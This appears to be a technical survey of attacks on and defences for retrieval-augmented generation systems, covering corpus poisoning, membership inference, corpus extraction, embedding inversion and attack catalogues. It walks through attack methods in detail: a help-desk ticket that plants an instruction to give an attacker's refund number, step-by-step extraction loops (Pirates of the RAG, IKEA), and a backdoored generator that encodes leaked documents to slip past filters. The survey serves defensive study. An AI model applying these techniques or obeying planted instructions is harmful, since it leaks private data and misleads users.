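Some systems extract people, things and the relations between them from documents, build a graph from these, and retrieve from the graph. Attacks on these systems, such as GRAGPoison and LogicPoison, therefore have to change the relations or the reasoning that uses them. A planted sentence may have no effect if the extraction step ignores it.

An attacker must add an image and a text together to attack a system that retrieves pictures with captions. Zhang and colleagues found that images and texts in such collections often match only loosely, so the attacker can easily meet this requirement by keeping one image and changing just the text.

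Agent memory differs more, because an attacker may be able to plant a record using only queries, as in MINJA. The agent can then retrieve the record in a later session and act on it. With minimal changes, the benchmark's team could use PoisonedRAG and similar attacks against agents.

### Answering from each passage separately

Most of these attacks rely on the generator reading planted and genuine passages together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG, which gives each retrieved passage to the model separately and combines the answers so that no single passage can decide the result. The ticket that imitates three documents would produce one answer, which would be counted once.

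With multiple-choice questions, the combination is a majority vote, and its guarantee is simple to derive. Suppose the system retrieves k = 10 passages and the attacker controls at most k′ = 1. The planted passage can push out only the lowest-ranked genuine one, so nine stay. If five of them support answer A, two support B and two support nothing, A leads by three votes. The attacker can add one vote to B, which isn't enough. In general, the result is certain if

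votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′,

counting only the genuine passages that are sure to stay. A lead of four to three would fail this test, because the attacker could force a tie.

Free text needs another method, since "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps those whose count reaches

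μ = min(0.2n, 3),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages. If all ten passages yield an answer, μ is 2, and a false number that appears in only one of them drops out. To certify a question, a separate program works out every set of keywords the attacker could cause to survive, generates the answer for each and keeps the worst. (Another version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions word by word, which suits longer texts.)

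When one passage in ten was malicious, Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, 31–38% of short-answer questions about recent news and 26–36% of short-answer questions from Natural Questions. These guarantees hold whatever the passage contains, even if the attacker knows the whole system. In tests with actual attacks on the short-answer questions, the attack success rate fell from as much as 97% to 15% or less. Without an attack, accuracy changed little on most of these questions, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

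### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee depends on useful genuine passages outnumbering malicious ones. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, Xiang and colleagues could certify nothing. The fraudster with five tickets may fill all five of the help desk's retrieval slots, and even two tickets are too many if only one wiki page gives the refund number. The experiments drew passages from Google Search, where several pages often repeat the same fact, but a company wiki may state it only once.

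With k = 5 and the same formula, μ can never exceed 1, so every keyword survives, including a false number from a single ticket. The help desk would have to retrieve more passages or raise the threshold, but a higher threshold can also remove correct keywords. Long tickets are also a problem because the ingestion script may split one into several passages, each with its own vote.

RobustRAG doesn't cover questions whose answer combines facts from several passages, because no single model call includes all of those passages. The company also can't certify a live answer, because the certification program needs the clean passages and the correct answer, so it measures robustness on a test set. Voting can also favour an honest mistake. If the refund number changed yesterday and four old tickets quote the previous one, the old number outvotes the new one on the updated wiki page.

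RAG Security Bench tested RobustRAG far outside the conditions its guarantee covers: nearly all the retrieved passages were planted. The table gives attack success on Natural Questions.

| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 57% | 31% | 5% |
| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94% | 41% | 28% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 62% | 26% | 4% |
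| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% | 7% | 53% | 1% |

TrustRAG looks best by a wide margin. It groups the retrieved passages by similarity, discards suspicious groups and lets the model combine the rest with its own knowledge. But in most settings its accuracy was more than 20% below that of an undefended system without an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that it often discarded every passage, even when all were genuine. The model can then use its own knowledge to answer questions taken from Google searches, but at the help desk, discarding every passage would prevent an answer, which is the aim of a blocking attack.

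### Newer defences

Later defences try to keep the benefits of isolation with fewer of its drawbacks. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers work up to April 2026, SDAG limits how far the retrieved documents can influence one another inside the model, and ReliabilityRAG looks for a consistent majority among them. RAGShield compares numerical claims across sources and over time, which could expose a return period that suddenly changes. RAG-Forensics traces a bad answer to the passages responsible, so that the operator can delete them and stop the attack from persisting.

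Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield as two of the few defences that have been tested against an adaptive attacker. TriShieldRAG failed such a test in 2026. Leaving out the copied question was enough to get poisoned passages past its filter, and its three models all read the same passages. RobustRAG instead separates the passages, but it also fails once most of them are false.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on where a passage came from and less on whether it looks abnormal. For example, the help desk could answer payment questions using only wiki pages that the finance team has approved. Customer tickets about the refund line would then not reach the prompts for those questions. The company would still have to control who can edit the approved pages.

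## Attacks that reveal the contents of the corpus

The table separates four attacks on confidentiality by what the attacker learns and what access the attacker needs.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a document the attacker already has is in the corpus | Query access |
| Extraction through answers | The text or facts in the corpus | Query access, often for thousands of questions |
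| Embedding inversion | The text behind a stored vector | A copy of the vectors, and usually a way to run the embedding model |
| Retrieval without permission checks | Passages meant for another user or company | An ordinary account |

### The membership game

Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference as a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the system.

1. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger chooses a corpus D and draws a document d* from it. On tails, d* comes from outside D.
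2. The attacker submits a question q.
3. The challenger runs the system on q and gives the attacker the answer y, together with d*.
4. The attacker guesses whether d* is in D and wins if the guess is right.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The system keeps membership private if, for every document d*, no attacker with feasible computing power can do noticeably better.

The game as written is a weaker test than a real attack, because the attacker asks only one question and sees d* only afterwards. A real attacker starts with the document and writes questions to suit it. A tester should therefore reveal d* before the questions begin and allow as many questions as the attacker's query budget permits.

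*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) proposed the simplest attack, in which the attacker pastes a document into a question and asks whether it appears in the context. In later tests, GPT-4o flagged every such question when asked to look for attempts to probe the context, and the attack's accuracy was only 52% to 81%.

### The Interrogation Attack

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) report those tests in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their own method, the Interrogation Attack, the attacker asks ordinary-looking questions that the system should be able to answer only if it has the document. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the generator or k.

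GPT-4o first writes a short description of the document, with keywords that help the retriever find it. It then writes 30 yes/no questions about details in the text, and the attacker puts the description in front of each one. A cheaper model reads the document and records the correct answers. The attacker puts the n = 30 questions to the RAG system and calculates

S = (1/n) · (number correct − λ · number of "I don't know" answers).

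The penalty λ applies to questions the system can't answer, because a system that can't answer probably lacks the document. With λ = 0.5, a system that gets 24 questions right and can't answer 2 scores 0.77, while one that gets 9 right and can't answer 15 scores 0.05. The attacker chooses a cut-off between "present" and "absent" by running the same procedure on similar documents that are not in the corpus. At the help desk, these could be tickets the attacker wrote but never filed.

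In one example, the target is a paper about a proximity sensor for spherical robots. The question mentions such a sensor and asks whether spherical robots typically have a sealed outer shell, without asking the system to reveal its context. GPT-4o flagged only 1.2% of the attack's questions. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 5% of them, compared with 12.6% of genuine questions to a medical chatbot.

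Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents, with 1,000 target documents inside each corpus and 1,000 outside. The system rewrote every question before retrieving three documents. The attack guessed correctly 84% to 96% of the time when it was allowed to wrongly label one in ten absent documents as present. The table shows the share of documents in the corpus that it found when that limit was one in a hundred.

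| Generator | NFCorpus | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 90% | 52% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 29% | 67% |
| Command-R 7B | 83% | 30% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 26% | 76% |

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 documents, of which only 10 are in the corpus. At the rates for Llama on NFCorpus, the attack would identify about 5 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so about two out of three positive results would be wrong. A positive result is much more likely to be correct if the attacker already had good reason to suspect that the particular document was in the corpus.

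The errors may occur because the corpus holds a similar document, or because the generator can answer without the document (the answer to the question about the robot's shell is not very hard to guess). Documents of two or three lines, like many support tickets, may not contain enough detail for 30 questions. The attacker also needs to have the document's text already. A repair shop with a copy of a complaint about itself could find out whether the customer filed it, but no one can use the attack to find out whether a named customer has filed a complaint they have never seen.

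Testing each document cost $0.017 at January 2025 prices. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reduces the number of questions to five by making each one more detailed and spreading them over the beginning, middle and end of the document. Naseh and colleagues see no countermeasure without a drawback for the operator. The system would have to answer questions about its own documents badly, or answer questions about absent documents equally well, which would leave little need for a corpus.

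### Why noisy retrieval can't hide a document

Arzanipour and colleagues propose differential privacy as a remedy. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means one record barely changes the probability of any output. The δ allows for a small probability that this protection fails. Arzanipour and colleagues apply the definition to the retriever, which adds random noise to every passage's similarity score and returns the k passages with the highest noisy scores. They state that the result is differentially private when one document is removed.

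This can't be true for any useful δ. Let S contain every search result that includes d*. Once somebody removes d* from the corpus, the retriever can never return it, so the probability on the right is zero:

P[d* ∈ R(q, D)] ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ.

If the assistant retrieves the official refund page for 95% of refund questions, δ must be at least 0.95 whatever the value of ε, so the guarantee provides almost no privacy.

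The same limit applies to every passage in the corpus. A retriever that always returns k of N passages has retrieval probabilities that add up to k, so

k ≤ N · δ, and therefore δ ≥ k/N.

At the help desk, that minimum is 5/100,000 = 0.00005. The retriever reaches this small value only if it is equally likely to return any passage, whatever the question. A program that published five random tickets would have the same δ.

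Adjusting the noise doesn't solve this problem. Arzanipour and colleagues suggest Laplace noise with scale 1/ε. Suppose the refund page scores 0.96 and every other passage scores 0. With ε = 1, the noise outweighs the scores, and the page reaches the top five only about 0.013% of the time. With ε = 100, it gets there almost every time, but then δ is close to 1. This kind of noise works when the list of candidates is public and only their scores are secret, but here the list itself is secret.

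The paper's final bound has a separate problem. It says that an attacker's probability of answering "present" differs by at most δ between a corpus with d* and one without it. The ε has disappeared. What the definition really allows is a difference of up to

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

which is about 0.46 when ε = 1 and δ is tiny. For example, a program that reports "present" 73% of the time when the document is there and 27% when it isn't satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0. By the paper's bound, those two percentages should be equal.

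The bound of δ does hold for the noisy retriever, but for a different reason. If the noise stays the same, removing d* changes the result only when d* was among the k passages returned, which happens with probability at most δ. The remedy still fails, because δ is large whenever retrieval works well.

Differential privacy is more likely to work later in the pipeline, where the output is newly written text that could have appeared with or without d*. The system could answer from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, and add noise to the vote counts. It would then tend to lose any fact found in only one passage, such as the refund number on a single wiki page. Privacy loss also accumulates over questions. Under the simplest rule, which sums the losses, thirty questions at ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 3.

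### Copying the corpus through answers

A typical extraction query combines text on some topic, which determines what the retriever finds, with a command to repeat the retrieved passages. Extracting one passage this way can be easy, but extracting many different ones is harder because similar queries keep retrieving the same passages.

Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, automate the search with a language model small enough for a home computer. Their program knows nothing about the target system. It keeps a list of topic words, called anchors, each with a relevance score, and starts from one common word. Each round has three steps:

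1. The program picks three anchors, favouring those with high relevance, and the small model writes some text about them.
2. It adds a command to repeat the retrieved passages and sends the query. If no passages come back, it tries the next of four commands.
3. It compares the returned passages with those it already has. New passages supply new anchors, while repeated ones lower the relevance of the anchors that appear in them.

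A help-desk ticket about passwords might mention a router, and tickets about routers might mention a warranty. The program stops when every anchor's relevance has fallen to zero.

Di Maio and colleagues tested this on three fictional assistants with 1,000 passages each. They counted a passage as leaked if the stolen version scored at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Some of the leaked passages may therefore be incomplete.

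| Corpus | Leaked after 300 rounds | Leaked by the end | Rounds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations between patients and doctors | 56% | 96% | 4,305 |
| Wikipedia passages | 20% | 79% | 9,805 |
| Biomedical texts | 27% | 89% | 8,155 |

These percentages would be much lower for a large corpus. If each question retrieves five passages, 300 questions can expose at most 1,500. That could cover all of a 1,000-passage test corpus, but only 1.5% of the help desk's 100,000 passages. Copying the help desk's whole corpus would take 20,000 questions even if no passage came back twice.

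### Extraction with innocent questions

An operator can look for commands to repeat passages, or block answers that copy long stretches of a document. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called IKEA that avoids both controls by using only questions a normal user might ask. One of these questions is about how genetic disorders appear in people and how doctors diagnose them. The attacker knows nothing about the system except the general topic of its corpus.

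IKEA also works from a list of topic words. It becomes less likely to pick words resembling those that earlier led to refusals or irrelevant answers. After a useful answer y to a question q, it looks for a new word w that is as unlike q as possible, on the condition that

s(w, y) ≥ γ · s(q, y),

where s is cosine similarity and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the question and answer have a similarity of 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the new word needs a similarity of at least 0.4 to the answer. The search therefore moves into new territory without leaving the subject. When the answers become repetitive, or the system refuses, IKEA starts again from another word on its list.

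Wang and colleagues report that IKEA extracts more than 91% of text chunks with a 96% success rate, despite filters on both questions and answers. The 91% is probably the share of retrieved passages that were not repeats, rather than the share of the corpus extracted. Their results table reports "extraction efficiency", which later researchers define as the number of different passages obtained divided by the number retrieved. One of the test collections has 112,000 rows, and retrieving 91% of it at four passages per question would take more than 25,000 questions.

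The attacker gets paraphrased knowledge rather than the original documents, but this can still be valuable. Wang and colleagues built a substitute RAG system from the extracted answers, and it performed nearly as well as the original on multiple-choice and open questions. Paraphrasing does not protect personal data, because a customer's address from a ticket is just as sensitive when the sentence around it has been reworded.

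*RAGLeak* (2026) describes another way to get past an output filter, in which the supplier backdoors the generator before the victim installs it. When a question contains the trigger, the generator writes the retrieved documents in an encoded form, so a filter that compares answers with the corpus finds no matching words. After installation, the attacker needs only query access.

### Recovered share and cost compared

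Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested six extraction attacks under the same conditions. Their retrieval score is

EE^R = different target passages retrieved / all passages retrieved.

The table gives averages over four collections: medical conversations, company e-mails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon facts. The last column converts the scores without a defence into the share of the help desk's corpus revealed after 200 questions, assuming k = 5 and the same rate of repeats.

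| Attack | How it steers retrieval | EE^R, no defence | EE^R, similarity threshold | Share of the help desk's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Strings tuned to land far from passages already taken | 60.9% | 24.0% | 0.61% |
| Random embeddings | Strings tuned to match the vectors of random sentences | 56.9% | 28.7% | 0.57% |
| CopyBreak | New topics, alternating with continuations of stolen text | 26.5% | 22.4% | 0.27% |
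| IKEA | Innocent questions | 24.5% | 31.3% | 0.25% |
| Random tokens | Random pieces of words | 20.3% | 11.2% | 0.20% |
| Random sentences | Sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% | 0.12% |

The similarity threshold discards passages that match the query poorly, even if they are in the top k. IKEA's score goes up under this defence, but that doesn't mean IKEA obtains more of the corpus, because the threshold reduces the number of passages retrieved, which is the score's denominator.

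DGEA performs best here, but Wang and colleagues found that IKEA did far better than it. The embedding model may partly explain the difference. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA works well only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the victim, whereas IKEA and CopyBreak work about as well with a different one. An attacker can download the help desk's embedding model, so DGEA would suit that target.

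To extract a passage, an attacker must also get the generator to reproduce it after retrieval. On a Vietnamese medical collection, the generator's answers reproduced about 99% of the retrieved text under DGEA and 2% under IKEA. When Qi and colleagues told the generator to summarise the passages instead of quoting them, the share under DGEA dropped to 13%. A filter that rejects questions with an obvious intent to extract text stopped most attacks but not IKEA. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeated more of their context than two smaller open models did, apparently because they follow instructions, including the attacker's, better than those models do.

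The attacks require different amounts of time and money. DGEA has no language-model fees but needs a long search to write each query. Di Maio and colleagues measured about 1,116 seconds per query for DGEA and 13 for their own attack, so preparing 200 queries would take 62 hours with DGEA and 44 minutes with theirs. IKEA and CopyBreak cost money because they call a language model repeatedly for each question. These are small obstacles for someone who wants a valuable corpus, and the number of questions the system will answer is likely to matter more. *LeakDojo* (2026), which studies leakage from more complex RAG systems, assumes that the attacker can ask only a limited number of questions.

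### Recovering text from stolen vectors

An attacker who obtains a corpus's embeddings can try to invert them to recover the text. The basic method is to guess a text, embed it, compare the result with the stolen vector, and improve the guess. An operator may guard the vectors less carefully than the documents because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

Suppose the stolen vector is (0.6, 0.8), from the password example. The sentence about the cafeteria has a similarity of 0.28 to it, and the one about resetting the office router has a similarity of 0.80. A guess about resetting a password scores higher still, and the exact sentence scores 1. Many different texts could share a vector with only two components, but such coincidences are much less likely with hundreds of components.

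In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a model to recover text from its embedding vector by repeatedly correcting a guess, and it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Longer texts were much harder to recover word for word. The method requires embedding each guess with the same model that produced the vectors, which is simple when that model is public. Keeping the model private gives limited protection. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without any matching pairs of texts, and could infer sensitive facts about the documents.

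Inversion matters only when the attacker has vectors without the text. The help desk's database insider has both and can read the tickets directly. A backup or analysis export that contains only vectors is a more likely target. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG. They found few proposals for protecting embeddings, and none for protecting the original passages stored beside them.

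### Passages meant for someone else

The fourth attack may require no skill. If the index has no permission checks, a customer can ask what other customers have complained about and get an answer. A customer can get stored passwords the same way, which attack catalogues list as credential harvesting.

A reliable access check takes place before retrieval. The system should compute R(q, D_u), a search over only the passages D_u that user u may read. Some systems instead search everything and then remove forbidden passages. If four of the top five results are staff pages, the customer gets only one passage, even though the index may hold many useful public ones. The missing results can also reveal that staff pages on the subject exist. Telling the generator not to disclose certain passages is even weaker, because they are already in the prompt.

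Unlike adding noise, searching only D_u prevents u from learning anything from the search results about a document d* that u may not read, however many questions u asks, because adding or removing d* does not change those results. This holds only if information about d* cannot reach u another way. For example, the system must not give a customer an answer saved for an employee who asked the same question. A method such as BM25 also lets forbidden documents slightly influence the ranking, because it uses word counts from the whole index.

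Companies that share a vector store need the same separation in every search. Searches also have to use the permissions of the person asking, because the check always passes if the assistant searches with its own account, which can read everything. The help desk can test this by using one account to file a ticket containing an invented word and another to ask about that word.

If customers may retrieve only their own tickets, the assistant can't use the solution in one customer's ticket to help another. Staff could publish the useful solutions as public pages with the personal details left out.

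### Which control answers which attack

| Control | Membership inference | Extraction through answers | Embedding inversion | Retrieval without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check before retrieval | Stops it for documents the user may not read | Same | No effect | Stops it |
| Limit on questions | Little effect, since 5 to 30 are enough | Slows copying of the whole corpus | No effect | Little effect, since one may be enough |
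| Filter on answers | Little effect on yes/no answers | Catches copied text, misses paraphrase | No effect | Catches recognisable items such as card numbers |
| Synthetic corpus | Depends on how much detail survives | Attacker gets rewritten text | Attacker recovers rewritten text | Limits the damage |

With a limit of 50 questions a day per account, an attacker with one account would need at least 400 days to retrieve every passage in the help desk's corpus. With 100 accounts, four days would be enough, so the limit must account for how easily people can open accounts. The limit doesn't stop an attacker who wants only one customer's address.

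A synthetic corpus replaces the original documents with rewritten or invented ones before indexing. Qi and colleagues tested a rewriting method called SAGE, which reduced the average similarity in meaning between answers and original passages to 53%, lower than the other defences they compared it with. They estimated that rewriting 112,000 medical conversations would cost $217 and take more than ten days, and that rewriting 517,000 company e-mails would cost about $6,100. Rewriting documents added later would increase the cost.

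Rewriting gives no formal guarantee by itself, because a paraphrased ticket can keep the customer's name. If a differentially private program generated the documents, the earlier objection to noisy retrieval would not apply, because the retriever would return invented passages that could have existed without d*. The guarantee would also hold for any number of questions, since the program uses the private data only once. But such a corpus would tend to lose rare facts, and it would suit the help desk's tickets better than its wiki page about refunds.

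Bodea and colleagues scored controls for relevance, which reflects how much attention papers give them, and for maturity. The maturity score averages the shares of papers that publish code, test on more than one dataset, and discuss the cost of deployment. Differential privacy for datasets scored (0.2 + 0.6 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.27 because, of five papers on it, one published code, three used more than one dataset and none discussed cost.

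| Control | Relevance | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or masking personal data in documents | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control for the vector store | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Differential privacy for the dataset | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Guardrails on answers | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Similarity thresholds | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic data | 0.12 | 0.67 |

These scores describe the research, so they are a poor basis for choosing controls. Synthetic data has the highest maturity in the table because of a single paper. Access control has the lowest, although databases have had it for decades and it is the only control here that fully prevents unauthorized retrieval. It scores low because the eight papers proposing it for RAG rarely tested it reproducibly. Query limits are not among the controls.

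Bodea and colleagues found no experiments that combined controls at different stages of the pipeline. An operator who masks personal data, filters by permission and checks the answers therefore has no published measurement of how much protection the three provide together, or how many useful answers they prevent.

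## How to organise an attack catalogue

In an attack catalogue, every entry has the same fields, such as where the attacker acts and what the attack damages, and links connect the entries. Someone who fixes a weakness can then look up every attack that depended on it. A simple list, such as "corpus poisoning, prompt injection, membership inference", may remind an operator what to worry about, but it doesn't show which of those attacks a customer with a ticket form could carry out, or whether one fix would stop two of them. A catalogue also needs rules for admitting entries. Without them, one attack may appear four times because four papers gave it different names, and a guess may be listed alongside an attack that somebody has measured.

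Links also let different people read the same catalogue in different ways. Nouyep and colleagues offer four views of their catalogue. For instance, a system architect sees the path from parts of the system to weaknesses, while a data protection officer sees only risks, the assets they affect and the available mitigations. No practitioners have tested these views yet.

### One ticket under four sorting keys

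Suppose a customer starts a ticket with "What number do I call about a refund?" and then tells the assistant to reply with the attacker's number. The table classifies this ticket by four common sorting keys.

| Sorting key | Where the ticket belongs | Who might sort this way |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline stage | Ingestion, where the customer acts, or generation, where the instruction takes effect | An engineer choosing where to put a control |
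| Security objective | Integrity | Someone assessing harm |
| Weakness | Unchecked data enters the corpus, and the model doesn't separate data from instructions | A developer looking for the root cause |
| Risk | Corrupted knowledge and a hijacked answer | A manager deciding what to fix first |

Only the security objective puts the attack in a single category. That category would change to availability if the ticket contained an instruction to refuse, even though the customer would use the same form and the same controls might stop the attack. Weaknesses are more stable categories but are often too broad. Nouyep and colleagues link 14 of their 16 poisoning attacks to the same weakness and no other, so sorting by weakness would group nearly all of them together.

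Nouyep and colleagues chose risk as their main key. They compared the candidate keys by counting how many items under each apply to only one type of RAG system (text, graph or multimodal). The counts were 0 of 12 weaknesses, 2 of 8 surfaces, 5 of 38 attacks and 5 of 41 risks. Attacks and risks tied, but they preferred risks because each one already combines an attack, a weakness, an asset and a security property. This comparison shows which key best separates types of system rather than attacks, and the refund ticket still belongs in two places when the catalogue is sorted by risk.

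Tran and colleagues sort attacks by objective, to show the intended harm, and defences by pipeline stage, because a defender can only intervene at particular points. The attack objectives are accuracy, privacy and fairness. Fairness attacks make a system's answers more biased against a demographic group, and a catalogue organised by confidentiality, integrity and availability would probably not separate them from other integrity attacks. But Tran and colleagues' scheme has no heading for availability, so it's less convenient for someone worried about attacks that make a system refuse to answer.

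In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sort prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, deliberately ignoring how it arrives and what it is for. Their six classes include plain manipulation of instructions, imitation of trusted formatting, and social engineering. An attack can have several labels. The refund ticket is plain manipulation of instructions, and if the attacker added a forged staff-notice heading, it would also count as imitation of trusted formatting. Half or more of the templates they labelled from existing benchmarks had at least two labels. This classification would help a tester write varied versions of the ticket, but not find out whether a customer can file one.

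Since each key suits a different reader, a catalogue should record all of them as fields and let people sort by whichever they need.

### The chain from system to harm

Nouyep and colleagues designed their catalogue by first writing a meta-model, which is a description of the structure that every entry must fit. They define it as

M = (E, R, C),

where E is the set of entry types, R the permitted links between them and C the constraints. There are seven types of entry and seven kinds of link:

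- A RAG system *exposes* surfaces.
- A surface *enables* attacks.
- An attack *exploits* weaknesses and *generates* risks.
- A risk *affects* confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- A mitigation *mitigates* risks and may also *remediate* weaknesses.

The last two links differ because a control can reduce harm without fixing its cause. The help desk reduces the risk if it deletes a false ticket after a complaint, but the next false ticket will get in just as easily. Checking tickets before indexing them addresses the weakness.

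Every attack must be linked to at least one surface, one weakness and one risk, and every risk must affect at least one security property. A program rejects entries that break these constraints. The catalogue can still contain a surface with no attacks, a mitigation linked to no risk, or a risk with no attack. Three of the risks come from standards rather than from attacks.

The catalogue itself contains the following entries.

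| Type of entry | Number | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | 8 | Documents, queries, retrieval, generation, knowledge graph, multimodal content, memory, orchestration |
| Attacks | 38 | 16 poisoning, 11 exfiltration, 5 inference, 4 injection, 2 degradation |
| Weaknesses | 12 | All from a public list |
| Risks | 41 | 20 integrity, 17 confidentiality, 1 availability, 3 affecting several properties |
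| Mitigations | 72 | 43 preventive, 20 detective, 9 reactive |

Orchestration is the part of an agent that plans steps and chooses tools. Nouyep and colleagues revised the structure as they read 43 publications, and the last eight required no new type of entry or link. This suggests that the structure is adequate, but the next paper could still add a new attack.

### Corpus poisoning under the eight rules

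Eight integration rules determine which links the catalogue may contain. The table applies them to corpus poisoning, the example Nouyep and colleagues use.

| Rule | What it determines | Criterion | Result for corpus poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surfaces of a system | The component is active and accessible | The system takes in documents, so it exposes the document surface |
| 2 | Attacks on a surface | At least one publication documents the way in | The PoisonedRAG paper does |
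| 3 | Weaknesses behind an attack | A mapping between public lists, or a root-cause analysis | The system doesn't verify that data is authentic |
| 4 | Risks from an attack | One main risk from the direct consequence, plus any reported knock-on effects | Corrupted knowledge |
| 5 | Asset at risk | A judgement based on the consequence | The corpus |
| 6 | Security property | Disclosure affects confidentiality, modification integrity, and denial availability | Integrity |
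| 7 | Mitigations for a risk | Evidence that they reduce its likelihood or impact | 11 mitigations |
| 8 | Mitigations for a weakness | Only preventive mitigations qualify | Any preventive ones that address the missing check |

The rules let an operator trace why a link exists, but some of them accept weak evidence. Rule 7 allows five kinds of evidence: defences suggested in attack papers, dedicated defence papers, recommendations from the public list of weaknesses, standards, and logical deduction. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that anyone has tested all 11 mitigations against corpus poisoning, but can check the tag on each link to see where its evidence came from.

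Rule 2 requires only one publication, but Damianakis and Psounis are stricter about adding a class to their scheme. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, not be describable as a technique within an existing class, appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and call for a different kind of defence. These criteria would be too strict for individual attacks, since a new attack usually starts with one paper, but they make more sense for the headings, which should change less often.

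The refund ticket fits both corpus poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The prompt injection entry lists the generation surface, a different weakness, a different risk and 7 mitigations, and its affected asset is the answer instead of the corpus. The two entries describe the same ticket at different stages, but none of the rules links one attack to another, so someone who looked up only prompt injection could overlook controls on who may add documents.

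### Filtering by six deployment properties

Nouyep and colleagues' filter adapts the catalogue to a particular deployment. Each of its rules can remove a risk, mark it as reduced or worse, or add a surface.

| Property | Value that triggers a rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of RAG | No knowledge graph | Removes 1 risk |
| Type of RAG | Not multimodal | Removes 4 risks |
| Source of documents | Internal only | Marks 4 risks as reduced |
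| Network exposure | Isolated | Removes 2 risks |
| Conversation memory | Off | Removes 1 risk |
| Location of the language model | Cloud or hybrid | Marks 3 risks as worse |
| Ability to take actions | Yes | Adds the orchestration surface |

The published example is a multimodal search engine for an online shop. It is open to the public, takes documents from open sources, remembers conversations and uses a language model in the cloud, but can't take actions. The filter removes only the risk involving knowledge graphs, which leaves 40 of the 41 risks. Three of these are marked as worse and the other 37 are unchanged.

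Nouyep and colleagues reply that the filter is mainly useful for distinguishing risks, not eliminating them. Their example also uses the most exposed configuration possible, so the filter looks weaker than it would for most systems. In the opposite case, an isolated text-only system with internal documents, no memory and its own language model, the filter removes eight risks and marks four as reduced, which still leaves 33.

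The filter doesn't distinguish risks very well either. Its rules affect only 15 of the 41 risks, so the other 26 look the same for every system. Some differences between systems also have no effect. For example, the source of documents can be internal, authenticated or open, but only "internal" triggers a rule, so the help desk's risk profile wouldn't change if it made customers log in before filing tickets.

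### Labels for surface, objective and target

Xu and colleagues use a simpler scheme, SLOT (surface, layer, objective and target). They label each attack paper with a surface, where the attacker acts, and each defence paper with a layer, where the defender intervenes. Each surface has a matching layer.

| Surface | Attack papers | Matching layer | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before retrieval | 42 | Integrity and origin of the corpus | 4 |
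| Retrieval | 5 | Hardened retrieval | 12 |
| Retrieved context | 1 | Isolation of passages and robust generation | 21 |
| Private knowledge | 16 | Access control and confidentiality | 19 |

The catalogue also labels both kinds of paper with a security objective and a fixed or aggregate target. PoisonedRAG's labels are knowledge before retrieval, integrity and fixed target. RobustRAG has the same objective and target but belongs to the third layer, because it lets poisoned passages through retrieval and limits their influence afterwards. A defender who compares the labels can see that RobustRAG addresses the same problem at a later point.

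When an attack involves several surfaces, Xu and colleagues give it a primary label for the first point in the pipeline where its central mechanism acts, and secondary labels for other important points. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), for example, plants passages in the corpus and appends an instruction to other people's queries. Its primary surface is knowledge before retrieval, and its secondary surface is retrieval. By the same rule, the refund ticket's primary surface is knowledge before retrieval, with retrieved context as a secondary surface.

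The table counts each paper only under its primary label, so the single attack paper under retrieved context doesn't mean that researchers have neglected planted instructions. Phantom plants one, but it counts under knowledge before retrieval because the attacker first adds a document to the corpus. The single paper is the 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues that established indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues put it under retrieved context because the instructions arrive in retrieved content, but the attacker also has to place that content somewhere before the system retrieves it. Knowledge before retrieval would be at least as defensible a label, and moving the paper there would leave retrieved context with no attack papers.

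SLOT labels whole papers and counts each one once, so it works better as an index of research than as a catalogue of attacks. It has no fields for weaknesses or risks. Xu and colleagues also propose a reporting card that includes the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, the victim's configuration, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence. The meta-model's four constraints don't require this information, but a tester needs it to turn an entry into a probe. A good catalogue would attach such a card to every measured result.

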